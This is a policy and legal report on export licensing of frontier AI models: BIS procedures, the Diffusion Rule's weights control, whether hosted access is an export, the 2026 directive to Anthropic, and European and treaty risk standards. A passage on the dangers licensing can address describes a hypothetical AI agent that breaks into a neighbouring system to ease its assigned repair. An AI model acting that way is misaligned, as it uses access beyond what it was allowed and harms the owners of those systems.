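# Commercial interests and safety in the export licensing of advanced AI

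## How export licensing works and what it means to export an AI model

An export license is a government's permission for one particular transfer of a sensitive item to a foreign country or person. Most trade doesn't require a license. Governments require one for weapons and for dual-use items, which are goods, software or technical knowledge with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Examples include sensors, chemicals, machine tools, advanced computer chips and, in one episode in 2026, AI models. In each decision, the government weighs the harm a transfer might do against the money and influence it would bring. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes that balance as a problem that has occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades.

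In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Other countries have their own systems, but the American one affects AI most directly because the leading closed models and most of the chip designs they rely on are American.

### From classification to decision

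Suppose a US manufacturer wants to sell a gravity meter to a survey company abroad. Prospectors use gravity meters to look for ore and oil, but the instruments also have military uses in navigation. Before shipping, the manufacturer has to answer five questions listed in BIS's *Part 732*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The last question covers customers who finance or ship goods for a weapons program, whatever they are buying.

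The item's classification depends on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions in which gravity meters come under entry 6A007. The manufacturer may classify the item itself or ask BIS, which must answer, but a mistake does not remove the need for a license. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is designated EAR99. Each entry also lists the reasons for control, which for gravity meters are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The manufacturer checks those reasons against the Country Chart, a grid of destinations and reasons. An X in the relevant square means that the sale needs a license, unless a license exception (a standing permission for a class of transfers) covers it. This system is called list-based control because the license requirement follows from a published technical description.

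An export may need a license even when the item and destination alone do not require one. End-use controls create a license requirement because of who will use an item or for what. They apply to all items subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items, and license exceptions generally do not override them. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which states that a named transfer now needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. It does not publish them, and broader public restrictions often follow. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that an April 2025 letter barred Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip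 to China without a license; Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record of the letter was the company's securities filing.

If the gravity meter does need a license, the manufacturer applies to BIS. *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives the bureau nine days from registering the application to approve it, announce an intention to deny it, return it, or refer it to other agencies. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency recommending denial must give its reasons and cite their legal basis, and one that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees.

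The licensing process is supposed to end within 90 days, or the case goes to the President. But the count is often paused while the applicant answers questions, officials check that the foreign buyer is real and reliable, or the buyer's government gives assurances about the use. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account too.

An approval may carry conditions, and breaking one is a violation in its own right. Within five days of deciding to refuse a license, BIS must send the applicant a notice with the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision as far as secrecy allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. BIS's *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications* gives the applicant 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind by the 45th day after the notice, the denial becomes final, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. This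 process leaves room for bargaining, and the manufacturer might offer a less precise instrument or drop a customer.

### The default that reviewers start from

The review policy for a license application depends on the kind of item and its destination. It usually gives officials a default decision. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, there is no default, and officials decide on the facts of the application.

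The default response to an export license application can depend on the item. The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states, set a "strong presumption of denial" for the largest rockets and drones, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). Systems with a range of 300 km or more that carry less than 500 kg get case-by-case review. A single rule can also set different defaults for different countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the most advanced closed models. It set a presumption of approval up to a national cap for many countries and a presumption of denial for more sensitive ones, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*.

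Changing the default for reviewing license applications can matter as much as changing the control list. BIS used to refuse many exports of space launch vehicle items, even to close allies, until new guidance introduced case-by-case review. "It's not an automatic approval," an unnamed official said in Export Compliance Daily's *US has removed big barrier to space launch vehicle exports official says* (2025). The official predicted that many of the applications refused earlier would now pass easily, but gave no count of licenses to support this. A government that wants to sell more can keep an item on the list and relax the default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* did this in January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, moving sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

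### Exports without a border post

American controls follow an item after it leaves the United States. If the survey company later sends its gravity meter to another country, that is a re-export and may need a new US license. The controls also cover foreign products that have never been in the United States if they contain more than a set share of controlled American content, or if they were made directly with certain American technology or in plants built on it. The Diffusion Rule applied this logic to AI, so that a model trained abroad on American chips could fall under American control.

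A transfer can count as an export without leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is known as a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The provision does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation or an inspection of an item counts as a release if it reveals the technology. If a Canadian engineer reads a controlled design file in California, that legally counts as an export to Canada.

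These rules are designed for cases where one party transfers something to another, such as an instrument, a file or an explanation, but with AI models it is less obvious what is transferred.

### Three ways for a model to cross a border

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes as models improve, and there is no settled legal definition. The Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training (a one followed by 26 zeros), and BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model had reached it. Training produces the model's weights, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes as the numerical parameters that help determine the model's outputs.

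Copying a model's weights to a foreign computer comes closest to an ordinary export. Anyone who has the weights and the surrounding code can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge, and can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. The Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list as entry 4E091. It required a license to export them to any destination, with a presumption of denial outside a group of allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

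Far more foreigners use frontier models through hosted access. They send a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own servers and sends back only the answer. The provider keeps the weights and can watch for abuse or close an account. BIS's long-standing advice on cloud computing was that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Mayer Brown article on Mondaq cites three BIS opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that took the same view of cloud software and that the industry relied on until the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

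A developer can also make a model open-weight by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not cover technology and software that are available to the public with no restriction on redistribution. The Diffusion Rule kept this exemption, although a model whose license restricts redistribution might not qualify. The rule also did not control closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model.

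American law has therefore restricted publication the least of any export route, even though published material reaches every country at once and nobody can recall the copies. The exemption makes sense for the things it names, such as libraries, open conferences and journal articles, because there is little point in keeping information from one country when everyone else can read it, but it was not written with a working cyber tool in mind.

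### Which danger a license can address

Officials who call a frontier model a security risk may mean different dangers. An adversary state could gain military or intelligence power, for instance by using the model to find weaknesses in another country's networks. Anyone could misuse the model, including a domestic criminal who writes prompts that get around its safeguards. The model could also act outside its instructions. For example, an AI agent told to repair one program might break into a neighbouring system because that makes the repair easier.

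Export control was designed to address the danger from adversary states. In the 2018 act, Congress made it US policy to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and to serve foreign policy and international obligations (Justia, *Sec. 4811*, 2019). Licensing suits that purpose because everything officials examine in an application, from destination to end use, bears on whether a hostile state will benefit.

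Export licensing only partly protects against misuse. Officials can keep a tool from a known weapons trafficker abroad, but a license requirement does nothing about domestic users, and a customer who passes every check may still turn out to be a thief. Licensing helps least against a model that acts outside its instructions, since such a model is as dangerous at home as abroad. A government could make a license depend on safety tests, and the tests might well catch the fault, but they would amount to product regulation that covers only products with foreign users.

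The categories overlap in practice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department responded to reports of bypassed safeguards, a misuse problem, with a letter citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Just Security suggested that the department did this because, without broader AI safety rules, it may have only private, one-off directives to use.

### What the seller and the selling country stand to gain

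The interests on the other side include revenue and the jobs and industrial capacity that come with it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that the valuations of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. It also quotes a Deutsche Bank strategist's warning that lasting restrictions would be "not great news for U.S. tech firms". One purpose of controls under the 2018 act, published on the government's GovInfo service, is to strengthen the country's industrial base for present and future defense needs.

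Market share is harder to win back than a single lost sale. National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests among competing models. OpenRouter doesn't represent the whole market, but the figure shows that customers have alternatives. They may also leave because they doubt the supply will last. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could switch off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer along with the economies that build on them.

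Governments also want the influence they gain when foreign hospitals, ministries and start-ups build on their country's models and come to depend on its companies and standards. The Trump administration set up a program to export American AI, with the aim of global dominance. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former adviser to that administration, said that suddenly removing the best models from all foreign use had made the program's strategy irrelevant.

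Some advocates of exports deny that commerce and security conflict, because foreign sales pay for the research, computing power and skilled staff that produce the next generation of the technology, and a country that leads in the technology is safer. Refusing exports, they argue, gives the revenue to a competitor and shrinks that lead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes an older and more general form of this view, in which lost competitiveness, market share and jobs weaken the economy and therefore security. It also describes the opposing view, that security must come first and that controls do work against hostile states.

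The argument has force, but it holds for a given sale only if the income goes into keeping the lead and the lead it buys is worth more than the capability the buyer gains. Hosted access meets these conditions more easily than a sale of weights, because a subscription brings in money every month and the provider can end it, whereas a seller cannot recall weights once they have been copied. The argument alone cannot determine which licenses to grant, since every sale, even one to an adversary's army, brings in money.

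### The US position in December 2026

The United States has no published control aimed at model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 deleted entry 4E091, which had covered them. The government has controlled access to frontier models by letter once, for two Anthropic models, and lifted those controls on June 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Its controls on advanced chips are extensive. License requirements for the chips already covered about 40 countries before the November rule added five more, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

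## Which transfers of a model need a license

The Diffusion Rule's entry 4E091 is the only control on model weights that the United States has published. It is still US officials' fullest statement of which models should need a license and which are too ordinary to control. The United States has never published a control specifically for hosted access, and lawyers doubt that the existing rules cover it.

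### What entry 4E091 covered

Any later training, such as fine-tuning (training a finished model further on narrower material), also counted towards the entry's threshold of 10^26 training operations. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2025), the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it.

BIS exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measuring power only by the number of training operations. A closed model built on published weights was also exempt if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The percentage mattered only for open models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since below that size 10% is less than 10^25.

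Suppose that the most powerful open-weight model, Alder, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Anyone may download Alder, so its weights need no license. A company then trains a closed model, Birch, from scratch on 2 × 10^26 operations. Birch is over the threshold, but it took fewer operations than Alder, so it needs no license either. Another company's closed model, Cedar, took 5 × 10^26 operations, more than Alder, so the entry covers it.

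A business could also train Alder further on chemistry. It could keep the new weights secret and still sell them abroad without a license, unless the further training used more than about 3 × 10^25 operations.

Cedar's status could change without any decision by BIS. If someone published the weights of a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations to train, Cedar would no longer be ahead of the best open model and would no longer be controlled. The exclusion, as Mondaq describes it, applied no matter who published the stronger model or where. The control was also based on training operations, which are only a rough guide to what a model can do. A specialized model just under the threshold might be better than Cedar at finding software flaws.

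### Where a controlled model could go

The worldwide license requirement had an exception that covered many of Cedar's likely customers. It allowed exports to companies in an "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Country" if the company or its ultimate parent was also headquartered in one. These countries were a short list of close partners, including Britain and Japan. A Japanese company could even have kept Cedar's weights in a data center in India if the site met security conditions. The exporter had to supply certifications and reports.

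An Indian company that wanted the same weights would have faced a presumption of denial. The London subsidiary of a Chinese company would have faced one too, because BIS went by where the parent company was headquartered.

Developers could not avoid the control by working overseas, because the companion rule for models made abroad on American chips covered training, fine-tuning and compression. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also added a new warning sign for companies that rent out computing power: a request from certain foreign-headquartered customers for help training a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

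Companies headquartered in a listed country did not need a deemed-export license for foreign staff to work with controlled weights, provided those staff were permanent regular employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that a control without such an exemption could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix a dangerous model. Over time, he adds, it would also make foreign talent hard to recruit.

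### Why BIS left so much out

BIS presented the rule as serving both business and security. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) was subtitled "New Framework Advances AI Innovation While Protecting U.S. National Security". Most of the exemptions can be defended on both grounds, though not equally well.

The exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one has the clearest justification on both safety and commercial grounds. Refusing to sell Birch to a foreign army achieves little if the army can download Alder for free, and the refusal costs an American company the sale. But the exclusion uses the size of the training run to measure a model's strength. Birch might be far better than Alder at one dangerous task despite its smaller training run, and it could still be exported without a license.

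The allowance for further training looks more commercial. It let businesses adapt an open model to their own needs and sell the result abroad without a license. A small amount of extra training may add little danger, but 10^25 operations is a lot of computing for fine-tuning, and a developer could use all of it to make a model better at writing malicious code.

The exception for allies protected sales to wealthy markets. It also made sense for security, since companies in those countries are less likely to pass weights to a hostile state and BIS could check on them more easily. Free speech is another reason for the exemption for published weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the general exclusion of widely available software to First Amendment values of free access to information.

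### How the control ended

The Trump administration considered the rule too burdensome even with these exemptions. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies were due to begin complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The department published one version of the release in which it "announced" a rescission and another in which it "initiated" one.

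Only the second was accurate. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was merely explaining how it would use its discretion.

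By then, BIS had sent a rule on the subject to the White House budget office, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that February. The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, when BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day and ended a weights control that had been in the regulations for 22 months. In it, BIS confirms that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed, and Holland & Knight reports that the companion rule on foreign-made weights was also removed.

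Several accounts date the repeal too early. Harvard Law Review gives May 2025, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. The date affects the legal argument about the letter Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026. The control list still had an entry for weights on the day of the letter, although Harvard Law Review cites the entry's absence as the reason Commerce was unlikely to have used the list. But Commerce would have had to reverse its own non-enforcement policy to use the entry, which covered only weights, and Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive those.

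Since November 2026, there has been no export-control entry specifically for model weights. For most destinations, a developer would need a license to copy weights to a customer abroad only if the customer or the intended use triggered an end-use control, or if BIS had sent the developer an is-informed letter. A developer would probably not need a license to copy Cedar to a bank in India, but would need one to copy it to a Chinese military-intelligence agency.

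### Whether hosted access is an export

Commerce's letter required a license for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic's customers used over the internet. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and their "release" to foreign nationals anywhere. Neither description clearly fits a customer in Toronto typing a question and reading the answer, because the model stays on its server.

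BIS's past advice supports the view that such a customer receives no export. The first of its three cloud opinions, in January 2009, dealt with rented computing capacity, and BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. In 2011 BIS likewise advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licenses for the foreign administrators who ran its systems. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that, under the same approach, a company could host a program on an American server and let people abroad use it, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

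A hosted model easily meets most of those conditions, because the customer can't download it and receives no code or key. The condition about controlled technology is harder to meet, because a model can write out technical information that the customer did not have, whereas an online accounting program mostly rearranges the customer's own figures.

The opinions are also only BIS's interpretation of its own rules, and BIS can change that interpretation, as it has already done in part for chips. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips bound for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the earlier guidance. But National Law Review points out that the new control does not cover computing power rented from a data center inside the United States, so it does not settle how the rules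 treat a model hosted there.

The word "release" is another difficulty for the government. Commerce has to rely on it for foreign nationals inside the United States, because nothing crosses a border when they use a model. Pasting a design into a chat or showing source code during screen sharing can be a release, according to Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026), because the recipient sees the technology itself. But when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. A Fable customer sees no weights, architecture or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, it is "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model.

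### Replies open to the government

Commerce could answer that unrestricted access amounts to a slow, indirect transfer of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models this way.

Harvard Law Review responds that access to a model should not count as a release of the model just because the model could be distilled. It draws a comparison with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can work back from it, slowly and imperfectly, to human-readable source code.

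The comparison works for foreign nationals inside the United States. It is weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For them, the better argument is that Anthropic sends no code. Distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, without recovering the original weights. The new model may be just as useful to a rival, but it is hard to describe as a release of the first one. The danger comes from customers who send enormous numbers of questions, which could justify limits on volume or checks on suspicious accounts more easily than a ban on every foreigner.

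A stronger reply is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore qualify, and Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers some model outputs. This argument would avoid the dispute about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer.

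The argument, however, applies only to particular answers. Commerce's letter named two models but did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might contribute to. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested are again only potential access. Rozenshtein therefore argues that a complete ban on foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters reliably stop the dangerous answers. If they do, foreign customers receive nothing controlled, but if they fail often, the government could defend a broad ban as a precaution. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how reliable the filters were.

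The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The provision helps Commerce explain why it could act before writing a regulation and why it could control something that was on no list. But it allows controls only on exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so to control hosted access, Commerce would still have to show that a model answering a user's question is one of these.

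The other rule Commerce cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, and Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government might argue that any foreign customer could pass answers on to a hostile intelligence service, but so could an American customer, and that argument would let a rule about a few countries cover the whole world. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

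GAO notes that the 2018 act also authorizes Commerce to regulate certain high-risk activities by US persons. Such controls need not depend on whether anything was exported. But the two provisions that Harvard Law Review reports from the letter are not about those activities.

The Treasury Department has clearer authority over services, and its Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based ones. But that authority comes from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials", a category that may include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review concludes that none of the available authorities squarely supports the directive.

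Based on the published arguments, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export. An answer that contains controlled technical information may be one, and Commerce could most easily defend a restriction on that narrower basis.

### The bill and the lawsuit

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority by extending export jurisdiction to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the statute. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

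BIS's support for the bill counts against any claim that it already had the power, but does not settle the question, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm authority they believe they have. Enacting the bill would not by itself require a license for every hosted model, because the bill concerns remote access to controlled technology and no list entry now covers model weights. Commerce would still have to write a new entry or send another letter.

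A federal court in Washington came close to considering the question in the summer of 2026. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government there on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who lost access when Anthropic switched the models off. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the directive aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It also planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

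Legion argued that remote use of a model is not a release under the export regulations, and that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

The court never ruled, because the government withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Commerce could send a similar letter at any time, and the company that received it would face the same uncertainty. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, so the company would probably have to stop serving foreigners before it could argue about the law. Anthropic switched off both models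 for all customers on the day its letter arrived.

### European and British law

European law is more explicit about electronic transfers. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available electronically to people there. Putting a controlled file on a server in Paris for a customer in Brazil to download is therefore an export. British law, mainly the Export Control Order 2008, also covers transfers of controlled software and technology by email and other electronic means.

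Neither the EU nor the UK listed model weights as a controlled item when the EU updated its control list in 2025. Sending weights abroad from Paris or London would therefore ordinarily need a license only under the catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items for uses such as weapons of mass destruction or, in embargoed countries, certain military purposes. Both systems also base their controls mainly on the recipient's location and have no general equivalent of the American deemed export. A Canadian engineer's work on a model's weights in London would not normally count as an export to Canada.

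Hosted access is less clear. A European regulator could argue that a provider makes its software available to foreign customers by letting them use it online. The provider could reply that it makes only the model's answers available, much as in the American dispute. Because no model is on the list, the regulator would have little reason to raise the argument.

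## How export laws rank commercial interests against security

Export laws deal with the seller's commercial interests in three main ways. They can prohibit sales above a set level of risk regardless of revenue, let officials weigh a sale's benefits against its dangers, or take economic cost into account earlier, when the government decides which items to control.

Under a risk limit, officials may grant a license only if the risk that the buyer will misuse the item is no higher than the law accepts, whatever the sale is worth. Under a weighing rule, officials grant the license if the commercial value of the sale plus any benefit to security or foreign policy exceeds the expected harm, which is the harm's likelihood multiplied by its severity. Under a listing test, the government controls a type of item if the harm the control would prevent exceeds its cost to the country's economy. Officials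 then judge each application on security grounds alone.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell armored vehicles to a foreign police force at a profit of $20 million. Officials see a 30% chance that the police will use them against peaceful protesters and value that harm at $200 million, so the expected harm is $60 million. Leaving aside any security benefit, officials applying a weighing rule would refuse the sale. If the buyer then offered to invest $100 million in the manufacturer's factories, they would approve it, although the danger to protesters would be the same. With a risk limit of 25%, they would refuse both times. Under a listing test, the offer would have no effect, because the government already took commercial interests into account when it put armored vehicles on the list.

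No actual export law contains figures like these, and most countries mix the rules.

### The European and British limits

The European Union's rules on arms exports come closest to a pure risk limit. *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008) requires member states to assess every application to export military equipment against eight criteria. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) revised the criteria, mostly by adding to them. Member states already had to refuse a license if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression. They must now also refuse if the buyer might use it to help others commit repression, or for serious gender-based violence.

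Article 10 of the Common Position lets a member state consider how a sale would affect its economic, social, commercial and industrial interests, but these "shall not affect the application of the above criteria." The 2025 decision did not change the article. A government may therefore count jobs in favor of a sale that meets the criteria, but may not use them to justify a sale that fails them. It can also refuse a harmless sale for commercial reasons, such as keeping know-how from a competitor, because the Common Position permits stricter national policies.

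For some of the criteria, the seller's security interests (S) can't override the risk of harm any more than commercial value (V) can. Criterion five lets a government consider how a sale would affect its own defense and that of its allies, but this can't weaken the criteria on human rights, humanitarian law and regional peace. A government can't properly justify a sale that carries a clear risk of repression by arguing that it keeps a useful ally friendly.

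In December 2021, Britain replaced the criteria it had used as an EU member state with its own. *Trade Policy Update* (Trevelyan, 2021), the trade secretary's statement to Parliament, kept the eight subjects but changed several of the tests.

| Subject | EU test (2025) | UK test (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embargoes, treaties and other commitments | Refuse if the export would be inconsistent with them | Refuse if the export would be inconsistent with them |
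| 2. Human rights and the laws of war | Refuse if there is a clear risk of repression or serious violations | Refuse if there is a clear risk of repression or serious violations of the laws of war |
| 3. Conflict inside the destination | Refuse if the export would provoke, prolong or worsen it | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the items would, overall, undermine internal peace |
| 4. Regional peace | Refuse if there is a clear risk of aggression against another country | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the items would, overall, undermine peace |
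| 5. Security of the exporter and its allies | Take into account | Take into account |
| 6. Terrorism, organized crime and the buyer's record | Take into account | Refuse if there is a clear risk of use in terrorism or organized crime; take the wider record into account |
| 7. Diversion to another user or use | Take into account | Take into account |
| 8. The buyer's economy and development | Take into account | Take into account |

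The only economic factor in the table is the buyer's economy, and it counts against a sale. A poor country that wants to spend heavily on fighter jets may be a profitable customer, but officials have to consider whether the purchase would seriously hamper the country's development.

The British criteria have no equivalent of Article 10. Trevelyan's statement commits the government to supporting the defense industry, but the only factor it adds to the criteria is damage to Britain's international relations, which can be a reason to refuse a license in exceptional cases.

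The word "overall" in the British limit allows officials to weigh some effects against others. They might expect weapons to prolong one conflict and still approve them because they would deter a worse one. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the government called this a more holistic assessment. The effects being compared all concern peace and security, so revenue still has no formal place in the assessment.

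*UK's revised arms export criteria*, by the charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), objects to a different change. Several criteria now require refusal only if the government "determines" that there is a clear risk. AOAV believes this makes the test more subjective and limits legal challenges. The required level of risk is the same, but a critic now has to dispute the government's judgment as well as its facts.

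### What an "overriding" risk allows

The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, sets common standards for the states that have joined it. The United States never ratified it. Article 6 absolutely prohibits a state from authorizing a transfer that would break a UN Security Council embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. The same prohibition covers arms that the state knows would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

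Article 7 covers all other exports. The state first assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether anyone could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organized crime. It then looks for ways to reduce those dangers, such as checks after delivery. If an "overriding risk" of harm remains, it must refuse the license.

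States have argued about the word "overriding" since the negotiations. According to *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* (Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues, 2016), a draft of July 3, 2012 set an "overriding presumption against authorization" where there was a substantial risk of grave violations. By July 26, the drafters had used "overriding" to describe the risk instead. Several states tried to replace the word with "substantial" or something similar. At least one influential state wanted to remain free to arm governments under pressure, and in some cases armed groups, despite a risk of misuse.

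Read literally, the treaty requires a state to refuse an export only if the expected harm outweighs the export's contribution to peace and security. This reading explains why the treaty mentions a positive contribution, which would serve little purpose if only the level of risk mattered. It would also allow a state to arm people defending themselves against genocide, even if some of them might commit abuses. Clapham has warned, however, that this reasoning comes very close to claiming that the end justifies the means.

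Under other interpretations, Article 7 sets a limit on risk. New Zealand declared that it would refuse any export with a "substantial" risk of the listed harms. Switzerland and Liechtenstein would refuse if harm remained more likely than not after any precautions. These limits can lead to different decisions. A 30% chance that police will use armored vehicles against protesters does not meet the Swiss standard for refusal, but New Zealand might well consider it substantial.

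*Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposes another interpretation, in which a risk is overriding if precautions cannot eliminate or substantially reduce it. The clinic finds it hard to imagine precautions that would deal effectively with a clear risk of serious human rights violations, so under its interpretation most such risks would require refusing the export.

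The members of the Arms Trade Treaty have not chosen between these readings. One of the treaty's working groups planned a voluntary guide to Articles 6 and 7 that would not define a single interpretation. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the stricter reading could still become authoritative if enough states held to it.

Even on the literal reading, a state cannot weigh revenue directly against the risk of war crimes, because the only benefit named in the treaty is a contribution to peace and security. But that benefit can include the exporting state's own security, and governments often treat a healthy arms industry as part of it.

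*Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (Vestner 2019), a study of 58 states' reports on the treaty and 20 states' laws and policies, found at least two states that make this connection openly. They prohibit arms exports unless a special foreign policy or security interest justifies them, and they accept maintaining a national defense industry as such an interest. A government can use the same reasoning to bring commerce into Article 7, arguing that the sale keeps a factory open, the factory supports national defense, and national defense contributes to peace and security.

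### How commerce can enter unseen

Risk limits also leave officials wide discretion over how much risk to accept. The British government will not refuse a license over a "purely theoretical risk" and must refuse one over a clear risk, but many risks fall between the two. The European test for repression involves two uncertainties, because it is a clear risk that the buyer *might* misuse the equipment.

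An official who wants to approve a large contract can find that the risk is real but not clear, without mentioning the contract's value. The commercial value V is not in the inequality, but it can still influence the official's estimate of R or choice of L. Article 10 forbids this, but an outsider would see only the finding about risk.

Vestner found that states rarely define terms such as "clear," "high" or "substantial" risk. Few formally instructed officials to consider economic interests, but he argues that all exporting states probably consider them to some degree. His questionnaires and interviews did not reveal how officials balanced the different factors. Anyone outside the government would therefore find it hard to tell whether economic interests change decisions, and these findings don't prove that they do.

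Criteria that officials need only "take into account" are even easier to satisfy. Under the EU's criterion six, a member state could consider a buyer's record of supporting terrorism and approve the sale anyway. Vestner notes that the Arms Trade Treaty is stricter here, because it requires states to refuse a sale if the risk of terrorist use is overriding.

A vague limit is still useful because a government must defend its decision as a judgment about risk, and critics can then challenge the evidence. If the law instead lets the government freely weigh commercial interests against security, the government can concede the danger and reply that the sale was worth it.

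### Weighing in American arms policy

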